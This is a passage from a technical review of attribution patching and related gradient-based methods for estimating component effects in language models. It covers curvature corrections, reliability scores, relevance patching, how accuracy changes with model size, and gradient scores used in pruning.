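A few badly underrated components accounted for most of the remaining compute, and finding 90% of the top $K$ took much less compute than finding all of them. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of web text than on carefully matched prompts. This is encouraging because patching between unrelated texts changes activations in a less controlled way, but the test used only one such pair.

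Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs. When scores are averaged over many pairs, they recommend attribution patching with only the softmax repair for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimates match the size of the measured effects, and they used only Pythia models. Their main experiments patched from the contrasting prompt into the original one. When they reversed the direction on IOI, AtP\* did notably worse, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

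*When Attribution Patching Lies* tests its own reimplementation of AtP\* on Pythia-410M. The average error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons scored before their nonlinear function. But the reimplementation may not be the same method as the original, because the paper describes GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes", whereas the original blocks whole layers one at a time. The softmax correction also helps little when the components are whole head outputs or neurons, since it corrects the scores of queries and keys.

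### A statistical bound on missed components

Kramár and colleagues look for important components lower in the ranking by patching random subsets of the components they did not check individually. For component $n$, let $\bar i_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain it and $\bar i_-$ the average effect of those that don't. If effects are roughly additive, $\bar i_+ - \bar i_-$ estimates the effect of $n$ alone.

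They then test whether that effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$, using

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}},$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations within the two groups of subsets and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of subsets. A large $t$ is evidence that the effect is smaller than $\theta$. For example, if the difference is 0.020 and its standard error (the denominator) is 0.005, then with many samples the component's effect is below about 0.032 with 99% confidence.

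The bound for all the unchecked components is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can rule out for every one of them. Although some of the millions of tests will give false positives by chance, the usual correction for multiple testing is not needed, because the conclusion requires every test to succeed, including the one for the component with the largest effect.

Kramár and colleagues applied this procedure to the components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. In one case, AtP\* had missed a component with a large effect, and testing random subsets revealed it fairly early. In another, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept tightening with more samples. The procedure takes much less compute for averages over many prompt pairs, because each sample can use a different pair.

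The bound relies on effects being roughly additive and normally distributed. Interactions bias the estimate for a component by $p$ times the sum of its pairwise interactions, where $p$ is the probability that a subset includes any given component. Kramár and colleagues used values of 1% and 3%, which keep the bias small unless many interactions have the same sign. But the bound covers only the effect of changing one component alone, so even a very tight bound would not rule out a backup component that matters only after another fails.

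### Splitting the error into curvature and a remainder

*When Attribution Patching Lies* starts from a more exact version of the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching. If patching moves an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the error in the gradient estimate is

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta) - M(a)}_{\text{measured effect}} - \underbrace{\nabla M(a)^{\top}\delta}_{\text{estimate}} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

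$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes, so $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ measures the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ accounts for changes in the curvature between the original and patched activations. Its size is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the curvature can change.

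Halving the size of a patch therefore divides the curvature term by four and the limit on the remainder by eight. For small enough patches, the curvature term is nearly the whole error. In practice, patches have a fixed size, so the remainder may not be small. The paper estimates $L_3$ by measuring curvature at three points along each path. This gives only a rough limit, because the three points may miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. The limit held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

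### Why a component's own curvature is a poor guide

In the paper's tests on three model families, the curvature of a component's own nonlinear function predicted the error poorly, although it takes almost no compute to calculate. For a neuron that turns its input $z$ into the output $f(z)$, this local estimate of the error is $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

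The chain rule shows what the local version leaves out. Let $g$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to the neuron's output, so that $M = g(f(z))$. Then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\,f''(z).$$

The first term comes from curvature in later layers, such as their attention softmaxes and normalization. It can be large even where the neuron's own function is straight. The second term multiplies $f''$ by $g'$, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric, so two neurons with the same local curvature can have very different errors if the metric depends strongly on one and hardly at all on the other. For the output of an attention head, there is no function $f$ at the patched point, so any curvature must come from later layers.

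The paper concludes that later layers, rather than local nonlinearity, cause most of the error, but its results for neurons suggest the opposite. Patching before or after the nonlinear function has the same true effect, so the drop in median error from 35.2% to 4.3% must come mostly from no longer approximating that function. Pythia-2.8B shows a similar drop, from 35.4% to 6.2%. The local formula may do badly partly because it omits $g'$, and partly because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of a large change. A neuron's own nonlinearity can therefore be the main source of error even though local curvature alone is a poor predictor.

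### The reliability score

The proposed warning sign is the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate $\hat I$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}.$$

A score near 0 means that the curvature at the starting point would barely change the estimate. At 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. In the saturated example, where $z$ falls from 6 to 0, the curvature is tiny, but so is the estimate. The score is about 3, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable.

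On Pythia-410M, the paper tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons, and counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad ones (the recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These percentages imply that about 580 estimates were bad, of which the score caught about 520 and missed about 60. It also flagged about 920 estimates that were not bad. Flagging at random would have given a precision of about 16%, so the score helps, but most of its warnings are false alarms.

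A single threshold may not suit every use. In another experiment on the same model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of the components, and correcting those reduced the median error by just 10%. The score was much better at separating bad estimates from good ones for components with larger effects. Across all components, a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. When the components were divided into quarters by effect size, this figure was above 97% in every quarter except the one with the smallest effects.

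The reliability score can't detect a bend that occurs only further along the path. In the earlier example of a backup that switches on, the metric was $M = a + \max(0, 0.9-a)$, with $a$ falling from 1 to 0. This metric is linear around $a = 1$, so the score is 0, even though the gradient estimate is ten times too large. Sharp corners like this are less common in most current language models because their activation functions are smooth, but a smooth function can also be nearly straight at the start and bend later.

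### Adding the curvature to the estimate

The same calculation gives a correction term, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, to add to the gradient estimate. Storing the full Hessian would be impractical for large activations, but the correction uses only its product with $\delta$. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number to get $H\delta$. This takes one more backward pass.

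This correction helps when the curvature at the starting point is typical of the path, but otherwise it can be too small or too large. The table shows the correction for two changes in a sigmoid.

| Change in $z$ | True change | Gradient estimate | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 | −0.488 |
| −1 to 5 | 0.724 | 1.180 | 2.815 | 0.750 |

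From 6 to 0, the correction has the right sign but recovers little, because the curve is almost flat at the start. From −1 to 5, the curve steepens at first but later levels off. The correction extrapolates the initial steepening, which makes an estimate that was already too high much worse.

The last column uses the multi-step version, which divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recalculates the slope and the curvature at the start of each:

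$$\hat I_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)^{\top}\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, $K$, so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25. The method resembles integrated gradients applied to a single component, but it uses the curvature at each point as well as the slope.

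Even one correction step reduced the error in most of the paper's experiments. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where attribution patching had an average error of 22% of the range of measured effects on the five heads with the largest measured effects. One step raised this error to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. The patch was too large for the curvature at its starting point to describe the whole change.

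The remaining 18% error is harder to explain. With more steps, both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should converge to the measured effect of patching a single head. But integrated gradients still had an error of 18.5% with 35 steps, and the median of the multi-step estimates for 5, 10 and 20 steps had an error of 17.6%. Curvature along the path should have caused little error by then. Most of the remaining error may have another cause, such as a difference between the quantity being estimated and the patch used to check it. If so, the straight-line approximation caused only part of the original 22% error.

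### A badly underrated head in GPT-2 Small

Such an error can distort a ranking, as it does for head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 Small. *When Attribution Patching Lies* scored all 144 of the model's heads on 50 IOI prompts and compared the scores with activation patching results.

| Measure | Score for L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
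| Attribution patching plus curvature | 0.404 | 12 |

Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who patched the 20 highest-ranked heads would have missed this one, although it was among the ten most important. The head's reliability score was $(0.404 - 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$, far above the warning threshold of 0.3, so it would have been flagged. The correction recovered about half of the true effect, enough to bring the head into the top 20.

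The paper credits L4H11 alone with improving the overlap between the estimated and measured rankings at every cutoff it tested. That fits the top 15 and the top 20, where the correction added the one missing head and made the overlap complete. It can't explain why the top 10 improved from eight correct heads to nine, because L4H11 ranked only 12th even after the correction. Across all 144 heads, Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings barely changed, from 0.568 before the correction to 0.567 after.

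The paper calls L4H11 a "duplicate-token head" and attributes the error to how its detection of repeated names interacts with swapping the names. But Wang and colleagues, who mapped the IOI circuit, classified it as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. It had one of the two highest scores for this behaviour on random text. On IOI, it passes information about the repeated name to the token after that name's first appearance. Induction heads use this information in their keys to find the earlier mention. Their output influences later heads, which affect the queries of the heads that copy the right name.

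L4H11's effect therefore passes through at least two attention softmaxes, one in the induction heads and one in the name-copying heads. If either is saturated, the gradient would be too small. Saturation is a more likely explanation than duplicate detection, although nobody appears to have tested it on this head. Kramár and colleagues' softmax repair would not help, because the patched component is L4H11's output, not one of the keys or queries it influences.

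### Whether the correction is cheaper than patching

A correction is useful only if it takes less compute than measuring the effect directly. Attribution patching gets every estimate from the same backward pass, but correcting for curvature is harder to do for all components at once. The paper's appendix describes moving all the components together and reading each one's correction from a single Hessian product. That product also includes interactions between components, which should be excluded when estimating the effect of moving one component alone.

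The earlier AND gate, $M = ab$, shows the problem. In the clean run, the gradient estimate of −1 for corrupting $a$ alone is already exact, so the right correction is zero. But a Hessian product computed with both components moving together adds 0.5 for the interaction between $a$ and $b$, which wrongly changes the estimate to −0.5.

Avoiding this takes a separate Hessian product for each component, and patching the component may be faster. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, timed both on Qwen3-8B. One Hessian product took about as long as 15 activation patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the Hessian products ran one at a time.

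This also limits how useful the reliability score is for choosing which components to correct. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 gives 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. But the score contains the correction, so once the score has been computed, applying the correction takes no extra compute. The reported saving appears to leave out the compute needed for the scores. The scores could still help decide where to use several steps, but a researcher could patch those components instead.

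The follow-up compares the alternatives on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The figures below are for IOI, and the error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute measured effects. The curvature and integrated-gradient methods corrected only the 256 largest neuron estimates.

| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 |
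| Attribution patching, then patching the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.29 | 3.5 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.32 | 18.7 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 1.31 | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31 | 73.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

The corrections worked on the neurons they were applied to. One step was nearly as accurate as five, and using more points for integrated gradients made no difference. But patching the neurons with the largest estimates gave slightly lower errors in a fraction of the time, and correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336.

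Most of the remaining error was spread over thousands of neurons whose estimates none of these methods changed. Errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, and Guided-AP, the follow-up's own method, uses this to reduce the error. It patches a sample of 64 neurons with large, medium and small estimates and finds their median error. It then adds that median to every unchecked estimate and uses 192 more patches to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the total error on IOI nearly doubled when the follow-up took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

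Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, compared with using the same time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction is most useful for estimating the size of many small effects and makes little difference when searching for the largest ones.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can correct the estimated average effects on others. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on IOI, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration patches had favoured components with large estimates, whose errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

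## Agreement between gradients and interventions as models grow

Ye expects gradient scores and interventions to disagree more in language models than in small models. The best evidence on size comes from attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares it with activation patching on IOI in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* covers attention heads in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* covers neurons in models of up to 32 billion.

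The table lists the models by size. The first three columns of results give the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured changes in the logit difference. These results come from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who scored the outputs of whole layers. The two columns for heads use the log-probability of the correct token as the output metric. They give the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column gives the summed absolute error as a percentage of the summed absolute effects on the logit difference.

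| Model | Attention layers, IOI (correlation) | MLP layers, IOI (correlation) | Residual stream, IOI (correlation) | Heads, IOI (error) | Heads, factual recall (error) | Neurons, IOI (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.73 | | | |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 18% | | |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.67 | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 22% | 69% | |
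| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.68 | | | |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.74 | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | | | 15% | 42% | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 17% | 52% | |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.23 | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | | | | 20% | 53% | |
| Gemma-2-9B | | | | | 61% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | | | | | | over 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | | | | | | 1–2% |

### Whole layers

Agreement tends to fall in attention layers as models grow. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between parameter count and agreement is −0.83 for attention layers, −0.64 for the residual stream, and about zero for MLP layers.

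The trend for attention depends heavily on two models, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. Gemma-2-2B has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, yet its correlation is 0.94 and GPT-2 Large's is 0.46. Depth separates the models slightly better than parameter count does. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and Qwen2-7B has 28, while the other six have 26 or fewer. Depth is a plausible cause because a deeper model has more nonlinear steps between an early layer and the output. But Qwen2-7B has only two more layers than Gemma-2-2B, which can hardly explain a fall in correlation from 0.94 to 0.40.

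The MLP correlations are already low in small models, and a single layer may cause much of this. Nanda found that attribution patching fails on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which works almost like an extension of the token embeddings. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point to the same layer in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M. One bad estimate can greatly change a Pearson correlation. Suppose ten layers have effects of +1 or −1, five of each, and the gradient estimates them all exactly. If an eleventh layer has an effect of 10 and an estimate of 0, the correlation over all eleven is 0.31. The correlation of 0.01 for GPT-2 Large therefore doesn't mean that the gradient is uninformative for all 36 of its MLP layers.

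Agreement between gradients and interventions can depend as much on the test as on the model. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 for attention and 0.51 for MLP layers, while McCann found a correlation of 0.05 in the same model, based on only six whole-layer ablations.

### How relevance patching changes the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose a replacement for attribution patching called relevance patching, or RelP. It uses the same change in activation but multiplies it by a different coefficient:

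$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\rho_n .$$

Here $\rho_n$ takes the place of the gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. That method starts with a score at the output and passes it backward, and each layer divides what it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same. In practice, the software runs ordinary backpropagation with a few quantities held constant:

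- **Normalization.** Like GIM, RelP treats the layer normalization factor as a constant.
- **Activation functions.** GPT-2's neurons use $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. RelP treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant, so the coefficient is $\Phi(z)$ instead of the true slope, $\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z)$.
- **Gates.** The MLP layers of Qwen2 and Gemma-2 multiply two computed quantities together. RelP halves the coefficient for each, as GIM does.

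Linear layers keep their usual gradients. A relevance rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it, so their backward pass goes through the attention softmax as usual.

Two small examples show how these rules can help. For normalization, suppose the stream moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the metric divides the stream by its length, then subtracts the second coordinate from the first. For the gate, suppose the metric is the product of two factors, 2 and 3, and the patch sets both to zero.

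| Change | True effect | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized stream, $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| GELU, −1 to 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Product, $(2,3)$ to $(0,0)$ | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| GELU, −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.016 |

In the normalization example, the gradient misses half the effect. Normalization cancels any change in the stream's length, so the gradient omits any part of the change that lies along the stream's current direction. But the patch replaces the stream with one of the same length in a different direction, which removes the original contribution. Treating the normalization factor as constant is exact whenever the old and new streams have the same length, which is roughly what one would expect when two prompts differ only in the order of the names.

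In the last row, which shows a small change in a GELU, the gradient is nearly right and RelP has the wrong sign. RelP's coefficients are not slopes, so its estimates need not become accurate as the patch gets smaller. Its rules were designed to preserve a total, and whether they also predict the effects of patches has to be tested.

### What the recovery says about the cause

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, relevance patching (RelP) usually correlates better with activation patching than attribution patching does. RelP raised the correlation for MLP layers and the residual stream in all eight models. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.97 for attention layers and from 0.01 to 0.96 for MLP layers. The only decline was for attention layers in GPT-2 Small, from 0.98 to 0.96. RelP needs no more forward or backward passes than attribution patching.

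The recovery in GPT-2 Large makes two explanations for the model's low correlations unlikely. Saturated attention can't be the main cause, because RelP still uses the ordinary gradient through the softmax. Backup components that switch on only after a patch can't be the main cause either, because RelP uses no more information about them than the gradient does. Ye's argument that larger models have more redundancy therefore doesn't account for the drop in correlation from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 Large.

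That leaves normalization and the activation functions, the only steps that RelP changes in GPT-2. Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small hardly changed the errors of attribution patching on the residual stream, although Nanda had suspected normalization and the example above shows how it could cause large errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned the model to work without normalization and found about the same errors in the original model, the model without normalization, and a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

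This counts against normalization as the only cause and makes the activation functions a stronger candidate. It isn't decisive, because a model that has learned to work without normalization may have become more nonlinear elsewhere. Applying RelP's two rules one at a time to the original GPT-2 models would be a cleaner test, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report results only for the two rules together.

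Agreement recovered much less in Qwen2-7B, where correlations rose from 0.40 to 0.57 for attention, from 0.47 to 0.62 for MLP layers and from 0.23 to 0.55 for the residual stream. Saturation and redundancy could both contribute to the remaining error. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that attention needs better rules. Qwen2-7B is the only model above 3 billion parameters in their study, so it is unclear whether this error is typical of larger models.

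Changing the backward pass can also make estimates worse. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM, which changes the softmax gradient, increased the error on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 model-task combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the error rose from 18% to 55%. GIM has a different aim from RelP, but this result shows that RelP's success doesn't extend to modified gradients in general.

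### Task and size in the errors for attention heads

Model size seems to matter little for individual heads. On IOI, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports errors between 15% and 22% in all five models, with Llama-3.1-8B (20%) close to GPT-2 Small (18%). On factual recall, the smallest model has the largest error. The error rises from 52% in Gemma-2-2B to 61% in Gemma-2-9B, but one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend. On completing a range of years with a later year, the error falls with size, from 44% in GPT-2 Small to 36% in Pythia-410M and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. The 7% reported for Gemma-2-2B on this task is hard to interpret because, as the paper notes, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task needs as single tokens.

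The task appears to matter much more than the model. Across the eight errors from the four models with results for both IOI and factual recall, the task accounts for 86% of the variance and the model for 11%.

There are two reasons to doubt that factual recall itself is harder for gradients. The first is that the corruption changes with the task. The IOI prompts swap two names, whereas the factual prompts replace the third token with a random one from the vocabulary. The paper also reports a few tests that replace activations the same way in both tasks, and gives the median error over all heads. With zero ablation, the error was 19% for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, and 13% and 9% for IOI in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M. With activations from other prompts, it was 17% for factual recall, and 5% and 13% for IOI in the same two models. Factual recall still has the larger errors, but the gap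 is smaller, and the two tasks were tested on different models.

The other reason is that integrated gradients do not close the gap. In the paper, they were computed by moving one head at a time and averaging the gradient over ten points, which should give a value close to the measured effect.

| Model | IOI, attribution patching | IOI, integrated gradients | Factual recall, attribution patching | Factual recall, integrated gradients |
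|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% | 51.7% | 40.6% |

Within each model, integrated gradients removed about the same amount of error on both tasks (in Gemma-2-2B, 10 points on IOI and 11 on factual recall). If the straight-line approximation were much worse for facts, averaging the slope along the path should have helped much more there, so most of the extra error on factual recall must have another source. Sampling the slope at ten places along the path could miss a sharp change, but a mismatch between the estimate and the patch used to check it seems more likely, as it did for the remaining IOI error in Pythia-410M.

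So the 52% and 61% for factual recall probably overstate how badly gradients do on that task. These figures are still useful for comparing models tested in the same way, and they show no steady effect of size.

### Different measures of agreement

The comparison between tasks can even reverse with the measure of agreement. These are the results for attribution patching on the heads of Gemma-2-2B:

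| Measure | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the five most important heads | 17% | 52% |
| Overlap between estimated and measured top five | 87% | 47% |
| Kendall's rank correlation over all 208 heads | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Gradients do far worse on factual recall by the first two measures but slightly better by the third. Kendall's correlation counts every pair of heads equally, so the order of two unimportant heads matters as much as the order of the top two. The paper also averages the scores over prompts before calculating the correlation, which removes some of the prompt-to-prompt error. The top-five overlap is more useful for finding the main heads on one prompt.

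Attribution patching can be much less accurate on the important heads than on a typical head. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error for a head on a prompt was 4% of that head's effect, but the error on the top five heads was 69% of the range. Reporting only the median would make attribution patching look almost exact.

None of the three measures declines steadily with model size on IOI. Kendall's correlation is 0.57 in GPT-2 Small, 0.35 in Pythia-410M, 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. The top-five overlap is lowest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 78%, compared with 82% to 88% in the other three models, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads to choose from.

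### Neurons in models of up to 32 billion parameters

Attribution patching is much more accurate for individual neurons than for whole layers, even in the largest models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared attribution patching's estimates with the exact effect of patching each neuron in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and subject–verb agreement. In seven of the nine model–task combinations, the uncorrected error averaged less than 2%. In the other two, patching the 16 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer brought the average error below 2%.

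The accuracy did not clearly get worse from 14 to 32 billion parameters. On IOI, the error was above 2% for the smaller Qwen model and below 2% for the larger one. On factual completion, the larger model had the higher error.

Gradient estimates are more accurate for single neurons than for whole layers, probably in large part because patching one neuron is a smaller change. Suppose the metric is $M = s^2$, where $s$ is a sum of contributions from 100 neurons, and patching the whole layer moves $s$ from 1 to 2. The true change in $M$ is 3 and the gradient estimate is 2, which is a third too small. Patching one neuron moves $s$ from 1 to 1.01, so the true change is 0.0201 and the estimate is 0.0200, which is about 0.5% too small. The curvature is the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes from the size of the patch. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, so one neuron usually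 accounts for only a small part of the layer's change.

Adding up accurate gradient estimates for single neurons can still poorly predict the effect of patching a whole layer, because the sum equals the gradient estimate for the layer and has the same error.

Guided-AP's correction relies on errors having the same sign within a prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. Guided-AP reduced the error by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same amount of time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

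The smaller gains at 32 billion parameters are partly due to the fixed number of patches. Guided-AP used 256 patches per layer, which is 1% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B. On IOI, it reduced the error by 24% when the test covered only 1,024 neurons, and by 17% when it covered all neurons. The IOI result for this model also comes from only ten groups of prompts.

Errors this small are partly due to rounding. When the follow-up recalculated the reference effects with higher precision in the final readout, but kept the same estimates, Guided-AP's advantage in Qwen3-32B fell to 8–14%. It returned to 14–17% when Guided-AP's patches also used the higher-precision readout.

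For attention heads, the errors also recur across prompts. The follow-up split the calibration prompts for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in half, and heads' average errors in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.57 to 0.81. Most heads' errors were still in the same direction after averaging over 100 new prompts. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but can't remove this kind of bias.

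Subtracting a bias measured on other prompts is risky. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error on IOI by 52%, using a calibration that covered only 163 of the model's 784 heads.

These errors rarely affected the search for the most important components. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the top ten in Gemma-2-9B, so few of the top ten can be among the more than 14,000 unpatched neurons in each layer. More accurate scores do not always improve this search. In one setting for the heads of Qwen3-8B, a different way of choosing which heads to patch reduced the average error by 11% but lowered top-ten recall from 99.2% to 97.0%.

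### Two robot-control models

Models of similar size can also differ sharply in how well attribution patching works. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both build on vision-language models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters and add a separate transformer that generates the movements.

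Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, swapping in objects that weren't in the scene, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the instruction. They then restored the output of one attention layer at a time in the movement transformer and measured the change in the training loss. They computed the gradient on the same corrupted run that they patched, so the two methods were properly matched.

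In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95, and the rank correlation was 0.97. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero.

Reversed directions caused the most serious errors in π0.5. In four layers, attribution patching predicted that the loss would rise by between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but it fell by between 0.05 and 0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that a threshold or saturation is the cause. But leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25 and barely changed the Pearson correlation, so π0.5 must have other problems too.

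GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through separate layers that attend to the language model's output, whereas in π0.5 the movement transformer and the language model share their attention. This could explain the difference in correlation, but the models also differ in other ways, including their training. The comparison shows that a high correlation in one model does not guarantee a high correlation in another, even when the size, task and method are similar.

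### Scoring only the direct path in reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared component scores with activation patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which rate answers with a single number used to train chatbots. The correlations were weak or negative. However, the component scores are not full gradients, so the study tested a different method from gradient saliency.

The reward is a linear function of the final residual stream, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, and $h$ is the sum of all layer outputs. Nadaf therefore scores component $n$ by its direct contribution to the reward, $w^{\top}n(x)$. This score omits the component's indirect effect through later layers, which backpropagation would include.

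Nadaf took one pair of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety) and ranked 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers by the size of this score and by the effect of patching. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. For helpfulness in the model Skywork, the last three MLP layers had the highest scores, but the first two had the largest patching effects.

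Late layers act mostly through the direct path because few layers come after them, while the first MLP layer acts mostly through the layers that follow. The patch also replaced the first layer's output at every token, whereas the score used only the last token. The first layer's output at an earlier token can reach the reward only through later attention layers. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late layer changes. Leaving the indirect paths out of the score would produce much the same pattern without redundancy.

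The measured effects may also be unusual. Patching the first MLP layer changed Skywork's reward by 30 units, although the average gap between the better and worse answers on helpfulness was only 6.4. The two answers contain different words at the same positions, so inserting one answer's early activations into the other probably creates combinations that neither text would produce. The effect of such a disruptive patch would be hard to predict with any gradient score, whatever the size of the model. Running attribution patching on the same pairs would show how much of the error comes from ignoring indirect paths and how much comes from the straight-line approximation.

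## Weight-gradient scores in the pruning of language models

Pruning makes a model smaller by scoring the estimated importance of every weight, head or layer and deleting those with the lowest scores. Engineers then measure how much worse the model gets, which makes pruning a joint ablation of the lowest-ranked parts. It is also the closest available test of Ye's weight-gradient norm on large models, although most pruning methods use a different score, the gradient multiplied by the weight.

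### Pruning heads by the mask gradient

Michel and colleagues first zeroed heads one at a time. In the encoder of a translation model, this changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of 96 heads, and for four of those eight, quality improved. They then ranked heads by the mask gradient and deleted them in steps of 10%. They could delete 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in the text classifier BERT, with no noticeable loss, but quality fell sharply when they deleted more.

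Deleting heads in order of the mask gradient worked better than deleting them in order of their single-ablation effects, even though the mask gradient only estimates those effects. Most of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so much of their order was arbitrary. They were also net effects across examples, whereas the mask gradient averages absolute values.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, repeated the test on BERT with a random baseline. The table gives the average score on eight language tasks, on which the unpruned model scores 86.8. LLM-Pruner scores groups of weights by weight times gradient, and the version tested here always keeps the first three layers and the last.

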